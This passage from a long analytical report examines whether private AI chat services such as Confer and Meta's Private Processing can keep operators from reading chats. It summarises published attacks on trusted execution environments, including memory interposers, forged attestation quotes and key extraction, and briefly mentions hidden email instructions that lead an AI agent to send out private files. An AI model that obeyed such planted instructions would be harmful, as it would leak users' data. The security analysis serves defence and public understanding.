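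Before using the GPU, the virtual machine needs to confirm that it is a genuine NVIDIA chip with this mode switched on, that NVIDIA hasn't revoked its certificate, and that the GPU's attestation report is valid. Services differ in where this check runs. Solstone's client verifies the GPU's evidence on the user's device. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design from June, combines the attestation of the processor and the GPU, and describes a working prototype built with an Intel processor, an H100 and vLLM. Confer's image could also do the check itself, and the user could rely on the result because the measurement covers the code that performs the check. But Confer hasn't published how it attests the GPU, or whether the client receives any of the evidence.

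Experts complained about similar gaps in March, when Marlinspike announced the work with Meta. They regarded Confer as a leading approach to private AI but found documentation missing on its architecture, supply chain and risks, according to *meta taps signal creator moxie marlinspike to bring confer style privacy*, Particle News' summary of a WIRED report.

### How many people share a machine

Confer hasn't published this figure either. Some early readers concluded that every user, or even every chat, must have its own virtual machine and copy of the model, and wondered how anyone could afford it. Renting a high-end GPU around the clock costs far more than the $35 a month members paid at launch.

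Confer's design doesn't require a separate virtual machine for each user. Each user has separate session keys, but many sessions can connect to the same virtual machine, and vLLM's main attraction is that it processes many requests at once. Confer's users therefore very probably share machines. The TEE keeps the operator out of a machine's memory, but it doesn't separate one user's prompts from another's. The proxy and vLLM, which are ordinary software, have to do that.

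To save work, Solstone's model server keeps the results of processing recent prompts in memory until newer ones replace them or the machine restarts. Each user has a separate cache for these results, but jer and extro found by reading the server's source code that users share a second cache, for pictures. They intend to separate it or turn it off. vLLM can also reuse its work on earlier prompts, and Confer hasn't published whether it uses this feature, whether users share the cache, or how long a prompt stays there after the answer is sent.

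## Three views on AI chats the provider cannot read

People who understand this technology equally well still disagree about whether it makes AI chats private. Marlinspike thinks chats are private only if the system's design prevents the operator from reading them. Some cryptographers and civil liberties groups want the same privacy but doubt that a TEE can provide it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept access to most chats and offer rules about how they use it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wants the law to protect chats.

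### Confessions in a company's database

Marlinspike starts from how freely people talk to chatbots. He told TechCrunch that chat is a technology that "actively invites confession", and he suggested in his December 2025 launch post that it was the first to do so.

Marlinspike told Cowen that the confessions then go into a data lake, a large store of raw records that the company uses for training and analysis, Constantin reports. His launch post listed who could access such a store: the company's staff and business partners, hackers, future advertisers, and lawyers or governments with a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence). Contractors already read some ChatGPT conversations, as Cox (2026) also reported in *Humans Are Reading Your ChatGPT Conversations*.

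A company can store conclusions about people as well as their words. ChatGPT saves short notes about users, called memories, to use in later chats. Werdmuller (2026), in *ChatGPT knows everything about its users*, quotes Futurism's account of a study of these notes. ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without the user asking. About 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained "psychological insights" about the user. These figures describe only the notes the researchers examined, but they show how much a company can learn about someone from chats alone.

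Everyone on Marlinspike's list gets the chats through the operator. Advertisers buy access from the company, hackers break into its systems, and courts send it orders. Marlinspike therefore uses one solution for all of them, which is to prevent the operator from reading the chats. If it cannot read them, it has nothing readable to sell, lose or hand over. With only a privacy policy, the operator still has readable chats.

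In his March 2026 post, which Muffett quotes, Marlinspike recalled helping Meta build the Signal Protocol into WhatsApp ten years earlier. That gave billions of people end-to-end encryption by default, and he wrote that "we’re going to do the same thing again, for AI chat". Most of those people never chose encryption or learned what it was. On its own, Confer can protect only people who go looking for it, and it has to use open-weight models. Meta has far more users and is developing frontier models, the most capable of the day.

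Marlinspike also thinks privacy makes a chatbot more useful. He told Ars Technica that some Confer users had "life-changing conversations", partly because they shared information they had kept from ChatGPT. Someone who reposted the remark under the title *I wonder how a life looks like* clearly doubted that a language model could change anyone's life. The stories come from Marlinspike's own customers, and he gave no figures. A milder claim is easier to believe, since someone afraid to mention a symptom will get worse advice about it.

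He told Cowen that Claude and ChatGPT "are not operating private services", but that their makers could build one. To prevent misuse, he would have companies monitor their models instead of their users. According to Conversations with Tyler, he also argued that law enforcement should stay deliberately imperfect.

### Hardware instead of mathematics

Portnoy and Klosowski, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) in September 2026, doubt that a TEE on a company's server can replace the "mathematical guarantees" of end-to-end encryption. Someone who seized all of Signal's servers would still have to solve a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve to read the messages. The same kind of mathematics protects a Confer prompt on its way to the server, but the prompt is readable inside the TEE. Its secrecy there depends on the chip having no serious flaw, the manufacturer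 guarding its signing keys, and the operator not attacking its own machine.

Marlinspike told Cowen that cryptography relies on problems people think are difficult, and that he didn't know whether AI would break it. A mathematical breakthrough would threaten both Signal and Confer, but a flaw in a server's chip would expose Confer's chats and not Signal's messages.

Daniel Kahn Gillmor made the case against TEEs in more detail in a 2025 article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The article is about Private Processing, which Meta built so that an AI model could summarize WhatsApp messages inside a TEE. Gillmor finds three promises in any such system, and a user needs all of them at once: nobody can copy the data off the machine, the machine runs the software the user expects, and the client gets proof of this.

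Gillmor thinks the person most likely to break these promises is an insider at Meta, which keeps the machines in its own buildings. End-to-end encryption exists so that people don't have to trust the company that carries their messages. Gillmor writes that if they could trust Meta in all circumstances, they wouldn't need cryptography at all. Even a company that means well today may face hackers, political pressure, a court order or the whims of a billionaire. A fake machine could also pass the client's checks if someone coerced or tricked AMD or NVIDIA into giving up its signing keys.

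Gillmor also asks who will pay for the auditing. Meta had offered researchers compiled programs and the source code of "certain components", and a language model is hard to audit even under the best conditions. Confer avoids part of this complaint by publishing its source code, though most of its users won't read it. Gillmor's point about WhatsApp's extra privacy setting is weaker. The setting stops everyone in a chat from using its messages for AI features, and Gillmor takes this as an implicit admission by Meta that those features leak data. Meta may have wanted to give cautious users a way to opt out.

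Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, takes a position between Gillmor's and Marlinspike's. In *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, Green (2025) called Apple's Private Cloud Compute "a vastly weaker guarantee than encryption". Its security depends on Apple getting a lot of complicated hardware and software right, and it gathers a huge amount of valuable data in one place. Yet Green also thought it obviously much better than the servers of a company like OpenAI, where staff can presumably log in and look. He is more favourable in *The future of Siri* (2026), published in June, where he says private inference probably does protect data from the provider that runs the model, as its makers promise. His other worries are about what the model does with the data.

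Gillmor and the EFF wrote mainly about AI inside messaging apps, where adding a server can only weaken people's existing protection, and the other person in a chat may not have agreed to it. The EFF therefore asks app makers not to lower existing security and to give users an accessible way to turn off AI access. Confer's users, by contrast, would probably otherwise have asked ChatGPT the same questions. The technical criticism of TEEs applies fully to Confer, but Gillmor's conclusion that the convenience isn't worth the risk applies less well, because Confer's users have much less protection to lose.

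### What counts as an end

The critics also object to the term "end-to-end encryption" for these chats. In April 2025, Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* described a request as "encrypted end-to-end" between the phone and the TEE. Mark Zuckerberg more cautiously called Incognito Chat, the private AI mode that Meta launched in May 2026, "similar to" end-to-end encryption (quoted in Barczentewicz, *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, 2026).

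Green defines an end-to-end encrypted messenger as one whose messages are readable only on the participants' devices and by anyone the participants choose to share them with. By this definition, a messenger is still end-to-end encrypted if someone pastes a friend's message into ChatGPT, though doing so may betray the friend's confidence. *Can bots read your encrypted messages*, published by Tech Policy Press, agrees, but argues that an app that does the pasting for its users must process the messages in a way that preserves the encryption's guarantee, for example on the user's own device. It criticizes companies for broadening what counts as an end and where an end may be, and concludes that TEEs don't provide the confidentiality that end-to-end encryption strictly requires.

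Marlinspike's usage is defensible because the other party to the chat is the model, not a second person, and only the client and the model's TEE can decrypt their messages. Unlike with Signal, however, the operator that the encryption should keep out controls the machine at the other end.

Green distinguishes between what a term technically guarantees and what users understand it to promise. "End-to-end encrypted" accurately describes the connection to Confer's TEE, but people who know the phrase from Signal will wrongly assume that cryptography also keeps the company from reading chats inside the TEE. Marlinspike's other term, "private inference", doesn't carry that assumption.

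### Keeping the model on the user's device

Gillmor's alternative is to run the model at home. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a shorter post Gillmor signed "dkg" on a personal blog, calls this the baseline for anyone who wants AI in their chats. If the model runs on a laptop or phone, the question never leaves the device, so the user needs no proof of what a distant operator's machine is running. Portnoy and Klosowski also find AI less concerning when all the computing happens on the device. Even the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which thought Confer might be worth a try, told readers they could chat offline instead.

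Large models are hard to run on a phone. Gillmor concedes that a built-in model would make an app bulkier and would run much better on expensive hardware. Green had written in January 2025 that phones are short of processing power, memory and battery, and that even the best iPhone usually processes its owner's photos only while charging at night. Some phones cost $1,400, while a decent Android phone costs a couple of hundred dollars and can do far less. If private AI had to run on the device, people with expensive phones would have better AI.

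Homomorphic encryption would in principle let a large server work on a question without decrypting it. *AI Assistants*, a paper by researchers from New York University and Cornell, says that this gives the same confidentiality as end-to-end encryption but requires far too much computation to be practical for AI models. Green adds that the best methods could handle only models small enough to run on a weak phone, so there would be little reason to use a server.

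A model on the user's own device can still leak what it reads. Green gives the example of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, planning a business dinner for six. Its owner's messages mention that a guest called Mike is allergic to Szechuan pepper and is having an affair. To find a restaurant, the agent has to query a search engine or another company's model, and it could easily include a long list of facts about the guests. An outsider might also hide instructions in an email that make the agent send out private files. Neither a TEE nor running the agent at home protects the information the agent sends out. Confer exposes less than such an agent would, because it has only what its users type, upload or let it remember, but its web searches raise the same problem.

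Phone makers can also undermine a private app. Gillmor cites a warning from Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, that an AI service built into the operating system could read messages whatever the app's developers did. Signal does have some defence, as Cluley reports in *Signal blocks AI assistants from snooping on your encrypted messages* that in November 2026 it began blocking Apple's and Google's assistants from reading chats.

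### Better than a promise

Mikołaj Barczentewicz, a legal scholar, has written the most direct reply to these doubts. He accepts that Meta's system has gaps. Neither the connections between its GPUs nor the GPUs' own memory is encrypted, AMD's guarantees exclude certain attacks, and Meta hadn't yet given outside researchers everything it had promised them. He still thinks Meta chose the right design, because exploiting these gaps takes a sophisticated attack, while a routine subpoena or an employee with the right database password can expose chats with an ordinary chatbot.

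Gillmor finds a TEE weaker than Signal, and Barczentewicz finds it stronger than ChatGPT, so both can be right. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, describe the protection in Meta's Incognito Chat as "architectural rather than contractual", meaning that Meta has given up the ability to read the chats, while other companies only promise not to read them.

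Outsiders can also test such a system. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit, conducted before the launch of WhatsApp's TEE system, that found several flaws that broke its privacy. Meta fixed them. The auditors had a definite claim to test, though Gillmor could reasonably ask how many flaws they missed. A customer who reads a privacy policy has no comparable way to check whether the provider's staff obey it.

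This reply does not address the danger that a TEE, even if it is safer than an ordinary server, could do harm by making people too trusting. People tell a service more when they believe that nobody else can read what they write, and Marlinspike counts this among Confer's benefits. If the protection then failed, Confer's users would have more to lose than if they had been careful with ChatGPT.

### Readable chats with rules

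Companies that can read chats defend this access as useful and say they limit it. OpenAI's policy for business customers, which the Mozilla Foundation quotes, lets authorized employees open conversations only to resolve incidents, to recover a conversation with the user's permission, or where the law requires it. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would keep consumers' chats for 30 days, or for five years if users let it train on them. It argued that real conversations would help it improve its models and detect harmful content more accurately.

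The strongest argument for giving the provider access to chats is that it can act when one goes wrong. It can look into a complaint, find out why its model gave dangerous advice, or notice that a user is planning to hurt someone. OpenAI says it wants automated systems to look for safety problems and people to review only "serious misuse and critical risks", such as threats to someone's life. Society already accepts a similar arrangement in hospitals, which let staff open patients' records and rely on rules and penalties to stop them from doing so out of curiosity.

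Officials make a related argument about police work. In January 2025 Catherine De Bolle, then head of the European police agency Europol, told the *Financial Times* that technology companies had a responsibility to help police read encrypted messages. She compared an encrypted phone to a locked house that police have a warrant to search. She was talking about messengers, but the comparison extends easily to an AI chat in which someone planned a crime. Green reports that rules from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, already point towards detecting crime in encrypted messengers, and that the European Commission has considered similar proposals. Muffett expected Marlinspike's work with Meta to cause a "safety regulatory meltdown".

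Marlinspike answers that companies' rules can change. Anthropic's 2025 announcement is a fair example, since the company had not generally trained its models on consumers' chats before then, though it did ask users to choose whether to allow it. A court can also override a company's limit on how long it keeps chats, as one did in the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI.

The companies now defend readable chats only with reservations. While OpenAI was fighting that court's order, it announced a long-term plan for "client-side encryption" that would make chats inaccessible even to itself. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* quotes the announcement and interprets the plan as a TEE, though the quoted words don't mention one. Miller reports that OpenAI was testing private inference by November 2026. Anthropic had worked with the security company Pattern Labs on *Confidential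 Inference Systems* (2025), which sets out design principles and risks for running models this way. OpenAI still planned to keep its safety detection and human review alongside the encryption, and the remaining dispute with Marlinspike is about these exceptions.

### A legal privilege for AI chats

Altman has proposed a further protection he calls "AI privilege". A legal privilege lets people keep certain communications out of evidence, such as what a client tells a lawyer. Altman thinks talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor.

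American law on psychotherapists shows why somebody might want this. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that patients could keep their sessions with a therapist out of federal court. The Court reasoned that patients who feared disclosure would not speak frankly, so without this protection most of the evidence the courts gave up would never have existed. If people confess to chatbots as Marlinspike says they do, the same reasoning applies to those conversations. The Court also expected exceptions, for instance where only the therapist's disclosure could prevent serious harm. OpenAI's plan to review threats to life would fit such an exception.

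A privilege would keep a conversation out of court, but it would not stop a hacker or a curious employee, who are also on Marlinspike's list. Confer's users hold the keys to their own chat histories, and a court could order a user to open one. A privilege could excuse the user from obeying that order, which a TEE cannot do.

Barczentewicz wants AI chats to have both a legal privilege and technical protection. Lawyers keep secrets partly out of duty and partly because nobody can make them reveal what they never knew. An AI company that asks for the same treatment should therefore show that it couldn't reveal its users' chats even if compelled. On this argument, a TEE strengthens the case for a privilege, and courts would have less reason to treat the chats as ordinary company records. But Barczentewicz rejects the exceptions that OpenAI wants, because once a system can send some chats out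 for human review, users cannot know in advance which ones it will send.

### Five questions

Much of this disagreement depends on five questions that evidence can help answer. The first is whether the hardware can keep out an operator with physical access to the server. Gillmor's objection is strongest if it cannot. The second is whether code checking works well enough for users to know which program reads their messages. If it doesn't, they have to trust the operator even when the hardware is sound. The third is how much courts and onlookers can still obtain when both protections hold. A legal privilege would matter most if they can obtain a good deal. The fourth is whether companies can prevent misuse without reading what people write, since the case for readable chats rests largely on misuse. The fifth is whether private chat can offer the strongest models to people who will never go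 looking for it. Marlinspike's hopes for the work with Meta also depend on this.

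## Whether the chips keep out someone who holds the server

Confer can keep live chats from its own staff only if the server's processor withstands physical attacks by the server's owner. The owner can open the case, remove the memory and solder equipment to it. Intel and AMD have never promised that their chips withstand all such attacks. Since September 2025, researchers have shown that a physical attack costs far less than people had assumed.

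### Listening in on the memory

A confidential virtual machine keeps much of its encrypted data in memory modules, which plug into slots on the motherboard. Someone can record the encrypted traffic by fitting a small device, called an interposer, between a module and its slot.

The recording can still reveal information because server processors encrypt memory deterministically. The same data in the same place in memory always gives the same ciphertext, so an observer can spot repetitions and sometimes work out the data behind them. *TEE.fail* calls this a step back from Intel's earlier TEEs for PCs, which protected at most 512 megabytes. Intel accepted weaker encryption to cover a terabyte, and a virtual machine like Confer's, which contains Linux and a model server, needs the larger capacity.

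Two attacks from September 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, used interposers on DDR4, an older type of memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 survey by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that WireTap took under 45 minutes and used less than $1,000 of equipment. The WireTap researchers obtained a signing key for Intel's SGX enclaves. They then used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain for private data, and received the secret that its trusted machines share. Battering RAM let attackers read and write protected memory, as *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes.

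That October, Chuang and colleagues published TEE.fail, an attack that works on newer servers with DDR5 memory, which companies could until then regard as safe from both earlier attacks. They built a DDR5 interposer from secondhand parts for under $1,000, where earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000, and they think a computer hobbyist could do the same. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system's kernel, and an operator who runs the server already has that control. The Ritual engineer says the attack takes about 15 minutes, while Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a news report's figure of three minutes. Either is short enough to fit into a maintenance visit.

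The researchers extracted the key behind the chip's attestation from Intel servers that Intel's own checks rated "UpToDate", the highest status. Their result on AMD's Zen 5 processors was narrower. They recovered a signing key from a program running inside a confidential virtual machine, but not the key the chip uses to sign its quotes. AMD had added a feature to those processors that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it made no difference because an interposer reads the memory bus directly.

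### Why a stolen key is worse than a stolen chat

An attacker gains more from copying an attestation key than from spying on a single conversation through an interposer, because the key lets them sign a quote that reports any measurement, from any computer, even one with no TEE. The Ritual engineer notes that a quote the TEE.fail team forged with nonsensical measurements still passed Intel's verification at the top rating.

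A forged quote of this kind would pass all three checks that Marlinspike describes for Confer's client. The signature would be valid, and the forger could name their own handshake key in the quote and copy an approved measurement from the public log. The client would then encrypt the question about a raise for a machine that saves everything it receives. This would happen to every user whose connection reached that machine, and none of them would see a warning.

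Forward secrecy would still protect conversations that ended before the forgery began, even if the attacker had recorded the traffic. The stored history would also stay encrypted under keys from the user's passkey. But the client presumably sends the earlier conversation with each new question, so anyone who continued an old chat would give the attacker its contents too.

NVIDIA's GPU attestation fails as a result. Chuang and colleagues passed its check with an attestation from a different computer while running the actual work without any TEE protection. One of the applications they broke this way was a front end for a language model. They did not need to steal a key from NVIDIA, because a GPU's report is useful only if a trustworthy virtual machine confirms that this GPU is the one attached to it, and they could forge the evidence that such a virtual machine existed.

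How much of this applies to Confer depends on its processor, which Confer hasn't named. TEE.fail's worst result concerns Intel, but AMD's attestation keys have leaked in other ways. Shen and Qin describe 2021 work in which researchers obtained the signing secrets of AMD processors up to the Zen 3 generation by disturbing the chip's power supply at the right moment.

### The chipmakers' answer

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 processors as affected, and repeats that Intel considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. AMD had already given that reason in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* when it declined to fix another physical attack.

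A company may still fix an attack it considers out of scope. In December 2025 AMD released firmware updates against a different attack that needed physical access, though it said it had no obligation to (AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). It probably did so because firmware could stop that attack. The memory encryption, however, is built into the silicon, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change it. The researchers expect interposers to keep working for the foreseeable future.

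Schneier, a security technologist, doesn't accept the chipmakers' exclusion of physical attacks, because physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Rob Stubbs, replying under Schneier's post, thought he expected too much of a processor. Stubbs said a TEE mainly protects data from malicious software on the same machine, and resisting tampering requires a sealed casing like those on specialized security modules. Stubbs is right about what the chips can do. But SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* describes the same products as designed to protect against malicious insiders, who often have physical access to the server. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) lists cloud services, AI, finance and defence contractors among those relying on them. Confer promises more than the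 chipmakers do, since Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks, which are one way an operator might read the chats.

Newer chips haven't closed the gap yet. Intel (2026) describes a TDX mode with cryptographic integrity, which is meant to detect changes to memory, but this is unlikely to stop TEE.fail's interposer because it only reads. One reader of Schneier's blog quoted a stopgap from the researchers, in which software stores a changing counter beside each piece of sensitive data so that the ciphertext never repeats. The counter takes as much space as the data, which is tolerable for a few keys but would double the memory needed for everything a model server handles.

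### An attack that needs no access to the hardware

The chipmakers' answer assumes that an attacker needs physical access to the machine. Shen and Qin showed in May 2026 that this assumption is false for AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation with the current form of confidential virtual machine. Using only software, they extracted the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. The attacker must control the host system and replace the server's firmware, which the machine's administrator can typically do remotely.

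AMD had designed these keys so that a hole in old firmware wouldn't endanger newer firmware. Each release has a security version number from 0 to 255, and the chip derives a different secret for each number by hashing. In simplified form, with H as the hash function:

```
secret(255)   = root seed
secret(v - 1) = H(secret(v))
```

Someone who breaks into firmware version 10 gets secret(10). They can hash it to compute secret(9) and every earlier secret, but computing secret(11) would require reversing the hash, which nobody knows how to do. A client that requires version 11 or later is therefore safe from them. Shen and Qin obtained the root seed at the top of the chain, from which every secret can be computed. With it they could forge a report for any firmware version, so the minimum version that solstone's client enforces would not protect against them.

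AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack begins with a flaw it had disclosed in 2021. That flaw is in code fixed into the chip at the factory, so AMD cannot remove it from existing processors. Once a chip's seed has leaked, later firmware doesn't make the chip's reports trustworthy again. The sensible response is for clients to stop accepting Milan processors. NVIDIA has listed Milan among the processors that work with its H100 in confidential mode, so a private AI service could well be using one.

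Chipmakers can patch many other software attacks. Shen and Qin mention several from 2025 and 2026, and AMD has released updates with higher version numbers for some of them. Other attacks reveal patterns instead of contents. AMD's *TDXRay*, a bulletin about research on Intel's chips, describes how the host can trace which parts of memory a confidential virtual machine uses. AMD called such tracing a known limitation and advised programmers to write code whose memory use doesn't depend on secrets. That is realistic for a small encryption routine but much less so for vLLM. Faults in the service's own software are a separate danger, and Trail of Bits concluded from its WhatsApp audit that any input the measurement leaves out can become one.

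### Who could do this to Confer

Confer itself is in the strongest position to cheat, because the client doesn't check where a chip is and Confer already decides where users' connections go. It could buy a server, take the key from it, and use that key to answer users from an ordinary machine, without touching the servers they reach today. Nothing suggests that Marlinspike has done this, and discovery would ruin a company that sells little besides privacy. But the design was supposed to spare users from having to judge his character or a future owner's.

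If Confer rents its servers, the hosting company's technicians handle the hardware and its administrators control the software underneath the virtual machine, so they could attack the real machine. A stranger who had stolen a key elsewhere would have a harder time, because a forged quote is useless until a user's client connects to the forger's computer. The stranger would have to divert Confer's traffic and get past the ordinary encryption on connections to its website.

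A state could order the operator or the host to cooperate, or recruit one employee. The Ritual engineer, like Gillmor, counts the chipmakers among the possible targets. The engineer suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of every processor they sell, and that a government with those keys and the host's cooperation would need no interposer. The engineer admits that this is speculative.

Guards and locks make a physical attack harder. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. The engineer said an interposer attack there would be "loud", since several people would have to know about it and any of them might talk. Dionna Glaze, who worked on the firmware of Google's confidential machines before moving to Apple, has argued that no security layer is perfect and that the purpose is "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically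 too expensive". TEEs do fairly well by this standard. Barczentewicz made the same point about Meta's system.

But Google's guards protect only the servers in Google's buildings, and someone with a server elsewhere can forge a quote. The client therefore has to know where the chip is to benefit from the guards. Microsoft's cloud adds its own signature to the attestation, which shows that the machine is in one of its facilities. At the time of the Ritual engineer's survey, Google offered no such signature for ordinary confidential virtual machines. Intel has published a scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a host signs a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools weren't ready then, and AMD had announced nothing similar. Another project, Proof of Cloud, sends people to verify that a provider has specific hardware in its possession.

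Chuang and colleagues also suggest that clients accept a processor only if it is on a list of known processors in secure places. For Confer, that would make a key from a stranger's server useless. But the list would not stop Confer itself if Confer could quietly add a processor of its own. To prevent that, the host would have to sign the list, or the list would have to be in a public log, as the software releases are. Marlinspike's published description of the client's checks includes no such list.

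Chipmakers can also revoke a key once they learn it has been stolen. This works well when researchers extract a key, because they disclose it. A spy who kept quiet could keep using a stolen key for years unless the service regularly replaced its machines' identities. Intel's scheme would make replacing them easier, because resetting the processor gives it a new identity and cancels the host's old endorsements.

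### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Homomorphic encryption avoids the problem by never giving the server anything readable. In a toy example, the woman with the MacBook wants a server to add 5 and 8 without learning either number. She adds a secret 40 to the 5 and a secret 61 to the 8, and sends 45 and 69. The server returns their sum, 114. She subtracts her two secrets, which total 101, and gets 13.

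A language model also has to multiply, and this simple masking doesn't work for multiplication. Practical schemes for both operations hide each number with a little random noise, which grows with every calculation. The server has to keep refreshing the ciphertexts before the noise obscures the answer. This slow step, called bootstrapping, is the main reason cryptographers considered the method hopeless for chatbots.

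On 30 November 2026 Belfort, a company that grew out of the cryptography group COSIC in Leuven, released Bel-0, a working large language model that computes on encrypted data. *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) describes it as the first to run entirely on such data, and as over 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes. Bel-0 runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and begins to answer within five seconds. An interposer or a program on Belfort's servers would record only ciphertext, so secrecy doesn't depend on whether the chips can resist their owner.

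According to Belfort's *Current limitations*, Bel-0 produces 1.7 tokens per second and handles at most 513 tokens for the prompt and answer together, of which the prompt can use up to 128. The longest answer to a full-length prompt therefore takes almost four minutes. The preview serves one person at a time and remembers nothing between questions. All users share one secret key, and Belfort has published the means to generate it, so the preview is suitable only for test data. Testers have already run it with their own keys, but each user's key requires about 45 gigabytes of supporting keys on the server, so a million users would need 45 petabytes of supporting keys.

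Price is another obstacle. Belfort estimates that several users sharing a GPU could get 2,800 tokens per dollar. At that rate, the $35 a month Confer charged members at launch would buy just under 200 answers of 500 tokens each, from a model far weaker than the best open ones. Belfort plans a production release in 2027 and later models with 27 and 70 billion parameters. It also plans dedicated hardware, which it hopes will make encrypted AI cheaper by 2029 than running a model in-house. These are a young company's targets, but the improvement from minutes per token to more than one token per second makes them more credible than they would have been a year ago.

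Some of Confer's problems would remain even then. The server would still see the time, size and network address of each request. The user would have to trust the client, which sees the prompt before encrypting it. Belfort also offers no proof that the server ran the model the user asked for, so the server could run a different one without the user knowing.

### What would settle the question

Confer could partly address this by publishing which processors it uses and who houses them. Its client could also reject Milan chips and any processor not on a list that Confer cannot secretly change. Researchers could then tell which of the known attacks apply. At present they can't, because Confer's users could not distinguish a service on Milan servers in its own office from one on newer machines in a guarded data centre.

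The rest depends on the chipmakers. Intel or AMD would have to sell a server processor whose memory encryption doesn't turn the same data into the same ciphertext every time, promise that it resists attacks with an interposer, and give it to groups like Chuang's to attack. If those groups made a serious attempt and failed, Confer would have good grounds for telling users that it can't read their chats, even with physical access to the server.

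## Whether users can know which code reads their messages

Even an unbreakable chip would not keep a chat private if the program running on it saved every prompt. An image containing such a program would pass attestation as long as Confer had signed and logged it. Ars Technica reported in January that anyone can confirm that the published software, "and only that software", runs on the server. This check protects privacy only if someone rebuilds the software and reads its code, and if the client performs the check without faking the result.

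### Who rebuilds the releases

According to openinertia's copy of the image repository, third parties can reproduce every build in the log, and they can automate this. Someone would then have to read the changes since the previous release and judge whether they were safe, which takes much longer. Nobody appears to publish the results of either check for Confer.

A log can also expose a malicious release only after it has been published. If Confer released an image on Tuesday that copied prompts to another server, and a volunteer noticed on Friday, Confer would already have three days of chats. In the Hacker News thread *Private Inference*, Azmenak concluded that users have to trust Confer's releases in the short term, and expected Marlinspike's reputation to help keep the company honest. Reputation is a weaker safeguard against a thief who steals Confer's signing key, or against a future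 owner with less to lose.

Other projects also need outsiders to repeat their builds. *Who's reproducing the reproducible images?* (Pyrgiotis, 2026) discusses the problem for Dangerzone, a program that journalists and activists use to make suspicious documents safe to open. Dangerzone updates part of itself automatically, and its developers build the images every night on GitHub's service. A tampered build could soon reach users who have powerful enemies.

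Confer's users can at least trace a measurement back to source code, which puts Confer ahead of much of the industry. *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, a 2024 FOSDEM talk, described how clients often rely on a third party to tell them which measurements to accept, with no way to audit where those values came from.

*Attestable builds* (2025) proposes a way for outsiders to verify a program without rebuilding it themselves. A TEE downloads the source, commits to its hash and compiles it in a sandbox. The hardware then signs a statement linking that source to the finished program. Users would check the statement, but they would still rely on the same kind of chip whose keys researchers have already stolen. Somebody would also still have to read the source.

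### The web page that performs the check

In a browser, Confer's client is a web page that Confer's server sends again when the user reloads the site. *Trust on Reload* (2026), from the German research centre CISPA, describes how this endangers any end-to-end encryption in a browser. If the server's owner is malicious or under pressure, or an intruder controls the server, the server can at any time send code that steals the user's secrets and leaves no trace.

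If Confer wanted to read the chats of the woman with the MacBook, it could wait until she next logged in and send her a page that looked the same but skipped the attestation check. This would expose her new messages, and a page that also uploaded her root key would expose her stored history. Other users would still get the normal page. The transparency log would probably show nothing unusual, because in the published design it covers the software on the servers. This would be much easier than attacking the chips, since Confer would not need to open a server or forge a quote.

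The checking code is also a lot to audit. Tinfoil's first verifier for browsers was about 80 megabytes, mostly because it included software to check signatures and log entries. Users sometimes waited more than 15 seconds for the page to load. Tinfoil used this verifier for over six months before switching to a version written in JavaScript.

Marlinspike's description of private inference includes no remedy for a dishonest page, and Confer does not appear to have published one since. Its iPhone app helps somewhat, because researchers can examine an app before people install it, and Confer would need Apple's cooperation to give one customer a different version. These protections apply only if the app contains its own code rather than loading the web page from Confer's server. It would also help if the client's source were public. Ars Technica and a developer on the Privacy Guides forum named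 the image and the proxy as the software Marlinspike had released, and neither mentioned the client.

Browser makers are working on a more general solution. Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* describes WAICT, which Mozilla is developing with partners including Cloudflare, the Freedom of the Press Foundation and Meta. If a website opts in, the browser rejects any code from the site that isn't in a public log. Confer could then no longer send a single user a different page without leaving a record. WAICT is an early prototype in the test version of Firefox that users have to switch on.

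Two browser extensions already do something similar. Meta's Code Verify, from 2022, compares WhatsApp's web code with fingerprints that Meta has given to Cloudflare. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's WEBCAT, from 2025, is open to any site. Confer does not appear to use either approach.

### Whether the proxy can send prompts elsewhere

The developer on the Privacy Guides forum reported in the thread *Confer* that the published proxy can forward requests to OpenAI, the hosting company Together AI, or any other address that accepts OpenAI's request format. If Confer forwarded users' chats this way, the prompts would leave the TEE, and the company that received them could probably read them.

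The image repository does not settle the matter. The image includes vLLM, which suggests that Confer runs the model itself, but the proxy's code is in a separate project. What the developer saw may have an innocent explanation. vLLM also accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so the proxy could be using the setting for "any compatible address" to reach the model server beside it.

The developer had used a language model to help read unfamiliar code. The developer also wrote that free users got 15 minutes of unlimited chat, but the limit on Confer's price list was 20 messages a day, so the developer may have misread the code or seen a version that Confer didn't use. The developer's report is plausible but unconfirmed.

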